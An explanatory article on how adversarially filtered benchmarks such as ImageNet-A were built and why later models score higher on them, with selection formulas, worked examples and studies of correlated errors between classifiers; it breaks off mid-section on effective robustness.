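# Test sets filtered against one model: why ImageNet-A and similar benchmarks became easier for later models

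## What is adversarial filtering, and how was ImageNet-A made?

ImageNet-A is a test set of 7,500 photographs for image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. A team around Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2019. The team kept only photographs that ResNet-50, a very widely used classifier, got wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presented the set as a measure of how well classifiers handle hard real-world pictures. Later models score far higher on it than the models of 2019 did. Some of that rise may reflect better vision, and some may arise simply because nobody selected the pictures against the later models. Separating the two effects requires knowing fairly exactly how the set was made.

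### Classifiers, ImageNet and ResNet-50

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, such as "dragonfly", "toaster" and "school bus". For each picture, it computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into confidences that add up to 100%. It predicts the class with the highest confidence. Programmers train the classifier, a neural network, by adjusting its millions of internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions match the labels on a large collection of example pictures.

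ImageNet is the best-known collection of this kind. It holds more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories, all labeled by hand. In 2010 the project began a yearly contest using only 1,000 classes, and this smaller version, ImageNet-1K, became the field's standard benchmark. Researchers train on one part of it and report accuracy on another, the validation set. That set contains 50,000 images and is the default test of a classifier's ordinary accuracy, according to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test pictures for which the classifier's highest-confidence class is correct.

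ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional neural network, a type of network that slides small pattern detectors across the picture. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design in 2015. Its main novelty was a set of shortcut connections that add the input of a group of layers to the group's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) lists the standard ResNet-50 at 25.6 million parameters and 76.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

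### Selecting pictures for failure

Adversarial filtering means building a test set by discarding the examples that a chosen model gets right or that are easy for it. The chosen model is the filter model, though some papers call it the target and papers on language usually call it the adversary. The source pool is the full set of candidate examples before any are discarded.

The word "adversarial" comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Most of that research concerns artificial changes, where the attacker computes a tiny adjustment to a picture's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that changes the model's prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a real attacker can choose any picture, and could just collect ones that classifiers already get wrong. They used the term "natural adversarial example" for an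 unmodified real image that a classifier gets wrong although people can recognise it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to find weaknesses that the ordinary ImageNet test can hide. Its pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so a classifier can score well on them and still fail on messier scenes. Filtering out the images that a good classifier already handles is an easy way to find those scenes. Machine-learning researchers had long mined their data for hard examples, and language researchers had recently begun to filter test sets this way, but Hendrycks and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to apply adversarial filtering to images.

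### How the team built ImageNet-A

The team started by choosing 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They wanted every error to be glaring, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle rather than a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out classes that were rare (snow leopard), had changed in appearance since 2012 (iPod), were vague (spiral), were mostly background (valley), or overlapped (bee, bee house and honeycomb). Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the 200 chosen classes.

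The team used labels and tags to find candidate pictures for each class, downloading them from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. iNaturalist, a site where users post and label wildlife sightings, has millions of animal pictures, and the photo-sharing site Flickr has even more user-tagged pictures of objects. The pool had to be huge because the filter removed so many pictures. If the team had started from the original ImageNet test pictures, some classes would have had none left after the first round.

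The team filtered candidate pictures with two ResNet-50s. One was trained on all of ImageNet-1K and then trained further on only the 200 classes. The other was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and the team used only the logits for those 200 classes out of its 1,000. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures of the 200 classes. Each network classified ten crops, or cut-out parts, of every candidate picture, conventionally the four corners, the centre and the mirror image of each. The team removed a picture if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the true class a confidence above 15%, even if a wrong class ranked higher.

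This filter is much stricter than only requiring ResNet-50 to misclassify a picture. With two networks and ten crops, each picture had twenty chances to be removed, and the 15% rule then removed many of the pictures that the networks had only narrowly misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted errors like those that deliberate attacks produce, where the network has little confidence in the true class. Even so, a picture could stay in if the networks gave the true class a probability of 14%, well above the 0.5% expected from blind guessing among 200 classes.

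Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, recurred often. To keep them from dominating the test, the team filtered the images again and let each confusion appear at most 15 times. Graduate students then spent several months going through the shortlists for valid, high-quality pictures with only one class in them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the makers of ImageNet-A, adds that "high-quality" meant a single, recognisable instance of the class, and that the students memorised the class list so they could spot pictures that also showed another listed class.

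The dragonfly class gives a sense of the proportions.

| Stage | Dragonfly pictures left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After a basic filter with ResNet-50 | 8,925 |
| On the shortlist that the algorithm produced | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

About one in a thousand downloaded pictures reached the final set. The basic filter removed 89% of them, so ResNet-50 classified most of the iNaturalist dragonflies correctly, and ImageNet-A contains none of those. A score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't estimate how often a classifier fails on dragonfly pictures in general. The cap on repeated confusions also changed the mix of errors. If each wrong label could appear at most 15 times, a shortlist of 1,452 dragonflies must contain at least 97 of the 199 possible wrong labels. Rare and strange errors therefore make up a much larger share of the shortlist than of the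 failures before the cap was applied.

The last step, choosing images from the shortlist, depended partly on chance and taste. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 80 dragonfly images, and they say hundreds more on the shortlist would have worked as well.

Basart describes examples from the finished set as simple for humans but hard for models. The selection by hand was meant to rule out unreadable pictures and wrong labels as explanations for low model scores. But the students picked pictures in which they could recognise the object, just as the filter picked pictures in which ResNet-50 could not. Selection therefore raised human accuracy on the set and lowered ResNet-50's, so the size of the gap between them is partly the makers' choice.

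The team also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a classifier can detect that a picture shows something unfamiliar. Its 2,000 pictures show things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a ResNet-50 assigned each picture to one of those classes with high confidence.

### Why ResNet-50, and why filter at all

Basart says the filter model was ResNet-50 because it was in widespread use. This is sensible, since a test that defeats an obscure network would interest few people. But it is a reason of convenience, and it does not establish that ResNet-50's mistakes are typical of classifiers in general. The makers checked that afterwards by running other networks on the finished set.

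The filter was meant to remove pictures that a classifier can label correctly from a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with what the object is. In Basart's example, cows in photographs usually stand on green pasture, so a network can learn to output "cow" for pasture and be right most of the time. If a test is full of cows on grass, the score overstates what the network can recognise.

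Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates and described several such patterns of error. One ResNet-50 labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the image contained no pumpkin or carved face. A black-and-white dragonfly was labelled a skunk. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Pictures of a swimming alligator were labelled cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, and the prediction changed from one video frame to the next.

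These cases make the aim plausible, but the filter cannot test why a prediction is right. It removes a picture of a cow on grass whether the network recognised the cow by the grass or by its shape. The remaining images are those that these two ResNet-50s failed on, for any reason. Some of those reasons, such as relying too much on background, may affect nearly every classifier of the period, while others may come from the particular parameters of these two networks.

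### Replacing easy wrong answers

Researchers use the phrase "adversarial filtering" for several procedures, and the differences affect what a score on the filtered test set can mean. For ImageNet-A, researchers either kept an existing image or discarded it. In a multiple-choice test, they can also keep the question and replace the wrong answers.

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering under that name, for a test in which a model reads the start of a video caption and picks the most likely continuation. The correct ending comes from the real caption. A language model (a program that generates text) produced 1,023 candidate wrong endings per question. The procedure splits the questions at random, trains a group of simple classifiers on 80% of them, and applies these to the other 20%. Wherever the classifiers easily rank a wrong ending below the true one,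 the procedure replaces it with a candidate that they score higher. Zellers and colleagues repeated these steps until the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from about 60% to near chance. Human workers then checked the endings.

At this stage, no question is removed because a model can answer it. The classifiers looked only at style, such as an ending's length and word choice, because the team worried that style would reveal which endings were machine-written. The loop retrains its classifiers from scratch in every round, so it filters against whatever a classifier of that kind can learn from the data. By contrast, the two ResNet-50s used to make ImageNet-A stayed fixed throughout.

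### Removing predictable examples: AFLite

AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) deletes whole examples, as ImageNet-A's filter does, but chooses them differently. It treats an example as suspect if a very simple classifier can reliably predict the label from a strong model's features. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed AFLite for a set of commonsense puzzles, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) supplied the theory and wider tests.

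The main case in their paper is SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and a model classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither.

1. Train the filter model briefly on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers, its features.
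2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted features, on the training part, and record its predictions on the held-out part.
3. Repeat the split many times. Le Bras and colleagues used 64 splits.
4. Compute the predictability score of every example, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
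5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round (10,000 for SNLI), provided that their scores are at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few examples reach the threshold to fill a round, or when the set has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

In symbols, if $E(i)$ is the collection of held-out predictions for example $i$, and $y_i$ is its true label, the predictability score is

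$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

Suppose an example falls into the held-out part in 58 of the 64 splits. If the linear classifiers get it right 50 times, its score is 0.86 and it is a candidate for deletion. If they get it right 40 times, its score is 0.69 and it stays, even though they classified it correctly more than half the time.

Le Bras and colleagues treat filtering as an optimisation problem. They define a data set's representation bias as the expected accuracy of simple classifiers on held-out examples, given the chosen features. The ideal filter would find the subset with the lowest bias among all subsets above a minimum size, but there are far too many to search. However, the bias is a sum with one term per example, and each term is proportional to that example's predictability score. Deleting the highest scorers round by round is therefore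 a greedy approximation to the ideal filter. Repeating the deletion makes the filtered set harder. The language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% on unfiltered SNLI and 62.6% after the full procedure, but 72.1% on a set of the same size made by deleting the most predictable examples in one go with a single model.

Human accuracy on SNLI fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the algorithm may delete examples that are simply easy along with those with a spurious cue. The same may be true of ImageNet-A, but it is harder to see there because the students included only recognisable pictures in the final set.

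Basart says that the filters in language research remove only the easiest examples, while his team's filter for ImageNet-A selects only the hardest. Le Bras and colleagues also ran AFLite on ImageNet, using features from the network EfficientNet-B7, and kept 40% of the pictures. An EfficientNet-B7 trained on those pictures still scored 63.5% on the filtered validation set, down from 84.4% before filtering. So unlike ImageNet-A, an AFLite set keeps a broad range of moderately difficult examples, many of which the filter model can answer.

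### Writing examples while a model answers

All the procedures so far need a stock of real or machine-made candidates. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) instead had people write the candidates one at a time. A paid worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit that label, and then saw how much probability the model gave to each label. The worker kept trying until the model was wrong, for up to five tries in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked that the intended label was correct, and only model errors that passed this check went into the test set.

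Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, treat writing new examples against a model as a separate approach from filtering. The distinction is useful because newly written examples have no source pool to compare the finished test with. A writer can also learn from each failed attempt and deliberately target a weakness, which a filter running over downloaded photographs cannot do.

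The procedure is very similar to ImageNet-A's in one respect. Nie and colleagues report that the model in their first round scores exactly zero on that round's test set "by design". The standard ResNet-50 likewise scores 0.0% on ImageNet-A in the comparison in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. That score doesn't measure how hard the photographs are. It would be zero whether every other classifier also failed on them or another network of equal quality could name most of them.

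Phang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a test can fit one model's weaknesses so closely that it no longer measures the ability it was meant to measure. ConvNeXt-XL, which is much larger than the filter model, trained on more data and played no part in the filtering, scores 69.3% on ImageNet-A. Because the filter model's score is near zero by construction, it is unclear how much of a later model's score reflects greater ability and how much any other model would have gained because the photographs were not selected against it.

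## Why would a test filtered against one model be easier for another?

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still get different pictures wrong. A test made only of the first classifier's mistakes will then contain some pictures that the second gets right, even though it is no better at the task. The less their mistakes overlap, the more of these pictures there will be.

### The selection formula

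Call the filter model A and some other model B. Their error rates, $a$ and $b$, are the shares of the source pool that each gets wrong. Suppose the filter keeps exactly the pictures that A gets wrong. On those pictures B's error rate is

$$P(B\text{ wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{a},$$

and its accuracy is one minus that. A's own accuracy is zero.

If the two models' errors are independent, A's failure on a picture doesn't change the chance that B fails on it. Then $P(\text{both wrong})=ab$, and B's error rate on the filtered set is $b$, the same as on the whole pool. If the two models fail on exactly the same pictures, $P(\text{both wrong})=a$, and B scores zero on the filtered set, as A does.

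Real pairs fall somewhere between. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong})=ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

When A and B are equally accurate, B's accuracy on A's failures simplifies to $(1-a)(1-\rho)$. If the correlation is 0.6, B loses 60% of its ordinary accuracy on the filtered set, and A's accuracy falls to zero.

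### A worked example

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 pictures, model A fails on 200. Model B is equally accurate, and its 200 failures include 140 pictures that A also fails on. Model C, a later and better model, fails on 100, including 80 that A also fails on.

| Model | Failures in the pool | Accuracy on the pool | Failures shared with A | Accuracy on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80% | 200 | 0% |
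| B | 200 | 80% | 140 | 30% |
| C | 100 | 90% | 80 | 60% |

In the terms of the formula, the correlation between A's and B's errors is 0.625, and 0.8 × 0.375 gives B's 30%.

B gets its 30 points because the filter removes the pictures that A gets right. On the full pool, the two models are equally accurate, and each is right on 60 pictures that the other gets wrong. The filter keeps the 60 that only B gets right and removes the 60 that only A gets right. On the remaining pictures, B gets 60 right and A gets none.

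The same thing happens to C. It is right on 120 pictures that A misses and wrong on 20 that A gets right, so it leads A by 100 pictures, or 10 points on the pool. Filtering removes those 20 pictures and cuts the total from 1,000 to 200, which raises C's lead to 60 points. Most of that increase comes from the smaller total, since a lead of 100 pictures out of 200 would already be 50 points. A point on a filtered set therefore represents fewer pictures than a point on the pool, which complicates comparisons between generations of models.

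B scores 30% without being any better than A, so 30 of C's 60 points require no improvement. The other 30 don't exactly measure C's progress, however. A different model that also fails on 100 pictures, all of them among A's 200, would have fixed half of A's mistakes without making new ones, and would score 50% purely by improving. The two effects overlap, so subtracting B's score doesn't separate them cleanly. B's score is better read as a reference level, the score that a model not used for the filtering gets without being better than A.

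Filtering the same pool against B instead gives B a score of zero. A gets 60 of B's 200 failures right, so it scores 30%. If C also shares 80 failures with B, it scores 60% again. A now scores higher than B, although neither the models nor the pool has changed.

### How far do real models' errors overlap?

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. They wanted to explain why researchers had reused the same test set for years without much overfitting to it. Their measure of similarity was the share of test pictures on which two models are both right or both wrong. It averaged 0.85 over all pairs, against 0.62 if the models had made their mistakes independently. Writing $\eta$ for this similarity, they show that

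$$P(\text{both wrong})=\frac{a+b+\eta-1}{2}.$$

The 66 models had an average accuracy of 75.6%, an error rate of 0.244. For two models with this accuracy and average similarity, the chance that both are wrong is 0.169, which is 69% of A's failures. Another equally accurate model would thus get about 31% of A's failures right, close to B in the example. The true figure for equally accurate models is probably somewhat lower, because the average similarity includes pairs with very different accuracies, which can't agree fully.

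Mania and colleagues report that all 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the test pictures, equal to about a fifth of an average model's failures. This is far more than a simple account of difficulty would predict. If about 35% of pictures were hard and each model failed independently on 69% of those, the average accuracy and similarity would be the same, but there would be almost no chance of all 66 models failing on the same picture. So A's failures range from shared ones, which nearly every model of the period gets wrong, to model-specific ones, which an equally accurate model may get right.

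Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure that corrects for chance. Two accurate models will agree on most pictures just because both are usually right, so raw agreement overstates how alike they are. Error consistency, written $\kappa$, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=(1-a)(1-b)+ab.$$

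Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. For equally accurate models, $\kappa$ equals $\rho$, so it can replace $\rho$ in the short formula. The last column below applies the measured values to the worked example, where both are 80% accurate.

| Pair | Error consistency | Implied score on the other's failures |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | 0.793 | 17% |
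| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 23% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 54% |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 75% |

The measurements come from unusual images, such as line drawings and objects with another object's texture, so the last column is only a rough guide to photographs. CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, designed to imitate the visual system of primates, yet it made almost the same mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50. People's mistakes, by contrast, were largely unrelated to either network's, so a person no more accurate than the filter model would still do well on the images that model got wrong.

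The recent evidence for language models is less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

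But two models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. The selection formula uses the rate at which B fails where A fails, whereas Kim and colleagues start from questions that both have already failed. Goel and colleagues criticise error consistency because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. That is the right way to count for filtering, since a filter like ImageNet-A's checks only whether the answer was correct.

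*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But all 15 models failed on only 1.6% of questions, while the best model failed on 9.5%. If the test were filtered to keep only the questions the best model failed, at least one other model would already have answered about five in six of them correctly, though with 14 other models, a few of those answers will be lucky guesses.

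Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These are errors in stated probabilities, so the figure can't be used in a formula about right and wrong answers.

### What does it mean to be the target?

Models other than the one the filter targeted can still resemble it in several ways.

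The model that did the filtering, with exactly the same parameters, scores zero by construction. A retrained copy, with the same architecture and training data but a new random start, shares most of the original's weaknesses but not every individual mistake. A model with another architecture may still have learned from the same 1,000-class ImageNet pictures, and so may have picked up the same spurious cues. Models that learned from different data altogether are even less similar to the original.

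Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how much models' errors differ. They compared a ResNet-50 with networks of nearly the same accuracy, between 74% and 78% on ImageNet, to limit the effect of accuracy on the result. For each pair they counted the pictures that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest for retrained copies of the ResNet-50. It was higher for networks with different training settings, such as the learning rate, higher still for a different architecture, then for a different training objective, and highest for different training data. When models A and B are equally accurate, half of that count is the number of A's failures that B gets right. B's score on a test made of A's failures therefore rises in the same order.

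In one of their pairs, ALIGN, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, scored 75.5% on ImageNet without being trained on its pictures, slightly below the ResNet-50's 76.5%. Combining the two models' predictions gave 83.4%, a gain of 6.9 points over the ResNet-50 alone. Since the ResNet-50 got 23.5% of the pictures wrong, ALIGN must have been right on about 29% of those. The real share is probably higher, because the combined prediction won't always be correct when only one model is. So ALIGN, though slightly less accurate overall, would score around 30% or more on a test made of this ResNet-50's mistakes.

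The gains were also uneven across classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a version of CLIP, another network trained on captioned web images, did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made things but worse on nature. How much a new model gains can therefore depend on which classes the test includes.

Finally, a test can target the failures shared by a whole generation of models. If nearly every classifier of 2019 fails on a picture, a later model that names it correctly can do something the field as a whole could not. A peer like B would score close to zero on such pictures, so little of the later model's score would come from having escaped one model's filter. Even then, the test can show which old failures the later generation has fixed but misses its new ones, such as C's 20 losses in the worked example, because the filter deleted every picture that the old model got right.

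### Luck among the filter model's failures

A retrained copy scores above zero because of regression to the mean, which affects any selection based on a noisy measurement. Some of the chosen items had extreme scores only by chance, and those scores move back towards the average when the items are measured again.

ImageNetV2, a well-studied case, is a second ImageNet test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how the pictures were matched for difficulty. Recht's team wanted the new pictures to be as recognisable as the old ones, and measured this by the share of annotators who agreed that a picture fit its label. They used about ten annotators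 per picture, so the measurements were noisy. The candidate pictures from Flickr were generally less recognisable than ImageNet's, so a high score for one of them was more likely to be a fluke than the same score for an ImageNet picture.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If you flip each coin in a pile of fair ones ten times and keep only those that land heads every time, the ones you keep will look two-headed, but they will land heads only half the time on the next flip. In the first measurement, annotator agreement was slightly higher for the new pictures than for the original ImageNet pictures. When the team measured again with 40 annotators per picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they could explain all but 3.6 points of an average accuracy drop of 11.7 points. Matching with five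 annotators instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14.

For an adversarial filter, the noisy reading is one network's success or failure. Let $q$ be the probability that a freshly trained copy of the filter model fails on a given picture. The average of $q$ over the pool is $a$, and a second copy's error rate on the first copy's failures is

$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}=a+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{a}.$$

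If $q$ were the same for every picture, failures would be random and the second copy would score its ordinary accuracy. It would score zero if every $q$ were 0 or 1, because both copies would fail on the same pictures.

Suppose that in the pool of 1,000, every copy of A fails on the same 80 pictures, each copy has an even chance of failing on another 240, and no copy fails on the remaining 680. Each copy, including A, then fails on about 80 + 120 = 200 pictures. Of the 200 that A fails on, a retrained copy fails on the same 80 and about half of the other 120, or about 140 in total. These numbers match B's, so B could be A's design trained a second time.

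A stricter filter leaves fewer pictures that the model failed by chance. If the test-maker keeps a picture only when several independently trained copies of the model all fail on it, the numbers change as follows.

| Copies that must all fail | Pictures kept | Score of the next copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30% |
| 2 | 140 | 21% |
| 3 | 110 | 14% |
| 5 | about 88 | 4% |
| 10 | about 80 | under 1% |

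ImageNet-A's filter reduced the role of luck by using two networks and ten crops per picture. The twenty predictions were worth fewer than twenty separately trained networks because they were far from independent: the crops overlap, and each network's ten predictions share one set of parameters. The 15% rule also helped. If a network gives the true class 40% and a wrong class 45%, whether it gets the picture right is close to a coin flip, and the confidences show this without a second network. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored only 2.17% on the finished set, which is consistent with the filter having removed most of the luck.

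However, a stricter filter removes only pictures that the model failed by chance. If ResNet-50's design or training data makes every copy fail on a picture, then $q=1$ and the picture passes the filter no matter how many crops are tested, whether or not another kind of network could classify it correctly. A near-zero score for a retrained copy is therefore weak evidence that other kinds of network fail on the same pictures.

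### Why wrong labels survive

Mislabelled pictures cause about the most consistent failures possible. A classifier that recognises the object gives the right name and is marked wrong. Testing the picture repeatedly doesn't help, because every good model is marked wrong in the same way each time. Ambiguous pictures behave similarly if the model tends to choose the other defensible label.

If ten pictures in the pool of 1,000 have wrong labels and A fails on all ten, they make up 1% of the pool but 5% of A's 200 failures, and 12.5% of the roughly 80 pictures left by the strictest filter in the table. A classifier that always named the right object could then score at most 95% on A's failures and 87.5% on the strictest set. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures downloaded for ImageNet-A had been mislabelled and all of those had passed the basic filter, they would have made up 9% of the 8,925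 that remained. The selection by hand was meant to remove such pictures.

The final check of ImageNet-A by hand may have missed some bad examples. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of the images correctly. The other 10% could be human mistakes, ambiguous images or bad labels, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes. In language tests, where AFLite runs without a final check by hand, Phang and colleagues found that it tends to select examples whose labels annotators dispute.

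Bad labels also distort the measurements of overlap. Engstrom and colleagues looked at ordinary ImageNet test pictures that none of 36 annotators matched to their label, and found some that appear to be mislabelled. So part of the 4.7% that all 66 classifiers got wrong may be mislabelled too, and a low score for B on A's failures can come partly from labels that no good model should match.

### What a later model's score can show

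Suppose the model used to filter a test set scores zero on it and a later model scores 60%. If an equally accurate contemporary of the filter model scores 55%, most of the rise required no progress. If the contemporary scores 5%, the two older models largely shared the same failures, and the later model can do something they could not. The zero and the 60% alone can't distinguish these cases.

In the worked example, a model no better than A could score 60% only if the correlation between their errors were as low as 0.25. The convolutional networks that Geirhos and colleagues highlight had measured correlations of 0.7 or above, so another network of that kind would be very unlikely to score 60% without being better than A. This is much less clear for a model with different training data, as ALIGN suggests.

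The choice of reference matters because a retrained ResNet-50 shows only how much of a later score could be luck in one training run, not how much a new architecture or new training data would gain at the same level of ability. If the later model is a large network trained on captioned web images, the best reference is a weaker network of the same kind that matches the filter model's accuracy on ordinary images.

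## Did the images that fooled ResNet-50 fool other models too?

The images that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled most other networks of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues tested more than two dozen networks on ImageNet-A, and most scored below 11%, compared with about 90% on ordinary pictures of the same classes and 0.5% for random guessing. They took the low scores as evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared ImageNet-A scores with ordinary accuracy for a much larger group of networks, and attributed most of the resulting pattern to the filter.

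### Scores by distance from the filter model

The table lists some of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, roughly from the most to the least similar to the filter model.

| Network | Difference from the filter model | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained | New random start | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | Same design, three times as many layers | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Close relative with parallel paths in each block | 4.81% |
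| Res2Net-152 | Later relative that combines detail at several scales | 22.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Different convolutional design | 2.16% |
| AlexNet | Much older and shallower convolutional design | 1.77% |
| DeiT-small | No convolutions | 19% |
| DeiT-base | No convolutions, larger | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K | Same design, first trained on the full ImageNet collection | 11.41% |

Scores did not rise with distance from the filter model, which suggests that escaping the filter was not a large advantage. DenseNet-121 connects its layers quite differently from a ResNet, but it and the retrained copy of ResNet-50 each got about 160 of the 7,500 pictures right. AlexNet, from 2012, also had no part in the selection, and it did slightly worse than both. If its errors had been independent of ResNet-50's, then by the selection formula it would have scored about as well as on unfiltered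 pictures, and it gets 56.5% right on ordinary ImageNet. These networks scored only a point or two above chance, even though the pictures were not selected to fool them.

The networks that scored higher were mostly also more accurate on ordinary pictures. ResNet-152 has the same basic design as ResNet-50, but it scored nearly three times as high as the retrained ResNet-50 and well above DenseNet-121.

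The DeiT models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how to combine information from different patches, instead of sliding pattern detectors across the picture as a convolutional network does. DeiT-base still failed on more than 70% of the pictures, so many of ResNet-50's failures can't be peculiar to convolutions. But the scores don't show how much the architecture contributed, because DeiT-base also had a different training recipe, which included blending pairs of training pictures (Mixup).

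### The case for shared weaknesses

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that models have similar blind spots and make correlated errors. Some of their training experiments support this. A ResNeXt-50 trained only on ImageNet-A's 200 classes scored 89.22% on ordinary pictures and 1.31% on ImageNet-A. Adding training pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which is meant to make networks rely less on texture, raised the ImageNet-A score only to 2.09%. Training on deliberately altered pictures also helped only slightly, and the strongest version lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 81.88%. If most of the test pictures had been misclassified only because of quirks in two networks' parameters, such large changes in training should have raised the ImageNet-A score much more.

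They also pointed out that the object is harder to see in some of the pictures. A few are foggy or out of focus, and in others plants hide part of the object. Just making a network's mistakes different from ResNet-50's would not be enough for it to classify these pictures correctly.

*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The team trained variants of a small ResNet, usually changing one thing at a time: the architecture, the random start, the order of the training pictures, or only the tiny random differences that graphics hardware introduces. Error consistency with the original network, which measures agreement beyond chance, was around 0.7 in every case, so a new architecture changed the network's mistakes about as little as retraining the same one.

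This fits the nearly identical scores of DenseNet-121 and the retrained ResNet-50. It also reduces the concern that a strict filter keeps every failure specific to the filter model's design. If few failures are specific to the design, a filter that removes failures caused by chance will also remove most of the pictures that another convolutional network could have classified. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that architecture had a somewhat larger effect than the random start, but DenseNet-121's different architecture gave it no visible advantage on ImageNet-A.

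Meding and colleagues compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a network trained without labels and one trained on captioned images. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the ImageNet validation images, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. Label errors explained only a small part of that 11.5%. On the remaining 42.5% of images, agreement between models fell sharply, and for many pairs it was close to the level expected by chance.

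How often other networks also fail on the filtered pictures therefore depends on which pictures the filter keeps. If two networks have an error consistency of 0.7 and an accuracy of 69%, which is typical of the small ResNet variants, each should get about 21% of the other's failures right. DenseNet-121 got only 2% of ImageNet-A right, probably because the filter was strict and would have removed most of the pictures that some networks get right and others get wrong. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept every picture that a single ResNet-50 got wrong once, DenseNet-121 would probably have scored much higher. The 2% therefore overstates how closely convolutional networks' failures match in general.

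### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Networks that do better on a hard test set have often improved on ordinary pictures too. Taori and colleagues asked whether a network handles a change in the kind of picture, known as a distribution shift, better than expected from its accuracy on ordinary pictures. In their example, one network scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second network scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

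Their measure, effective robustness, compares each network with what is normal for its ordinary accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

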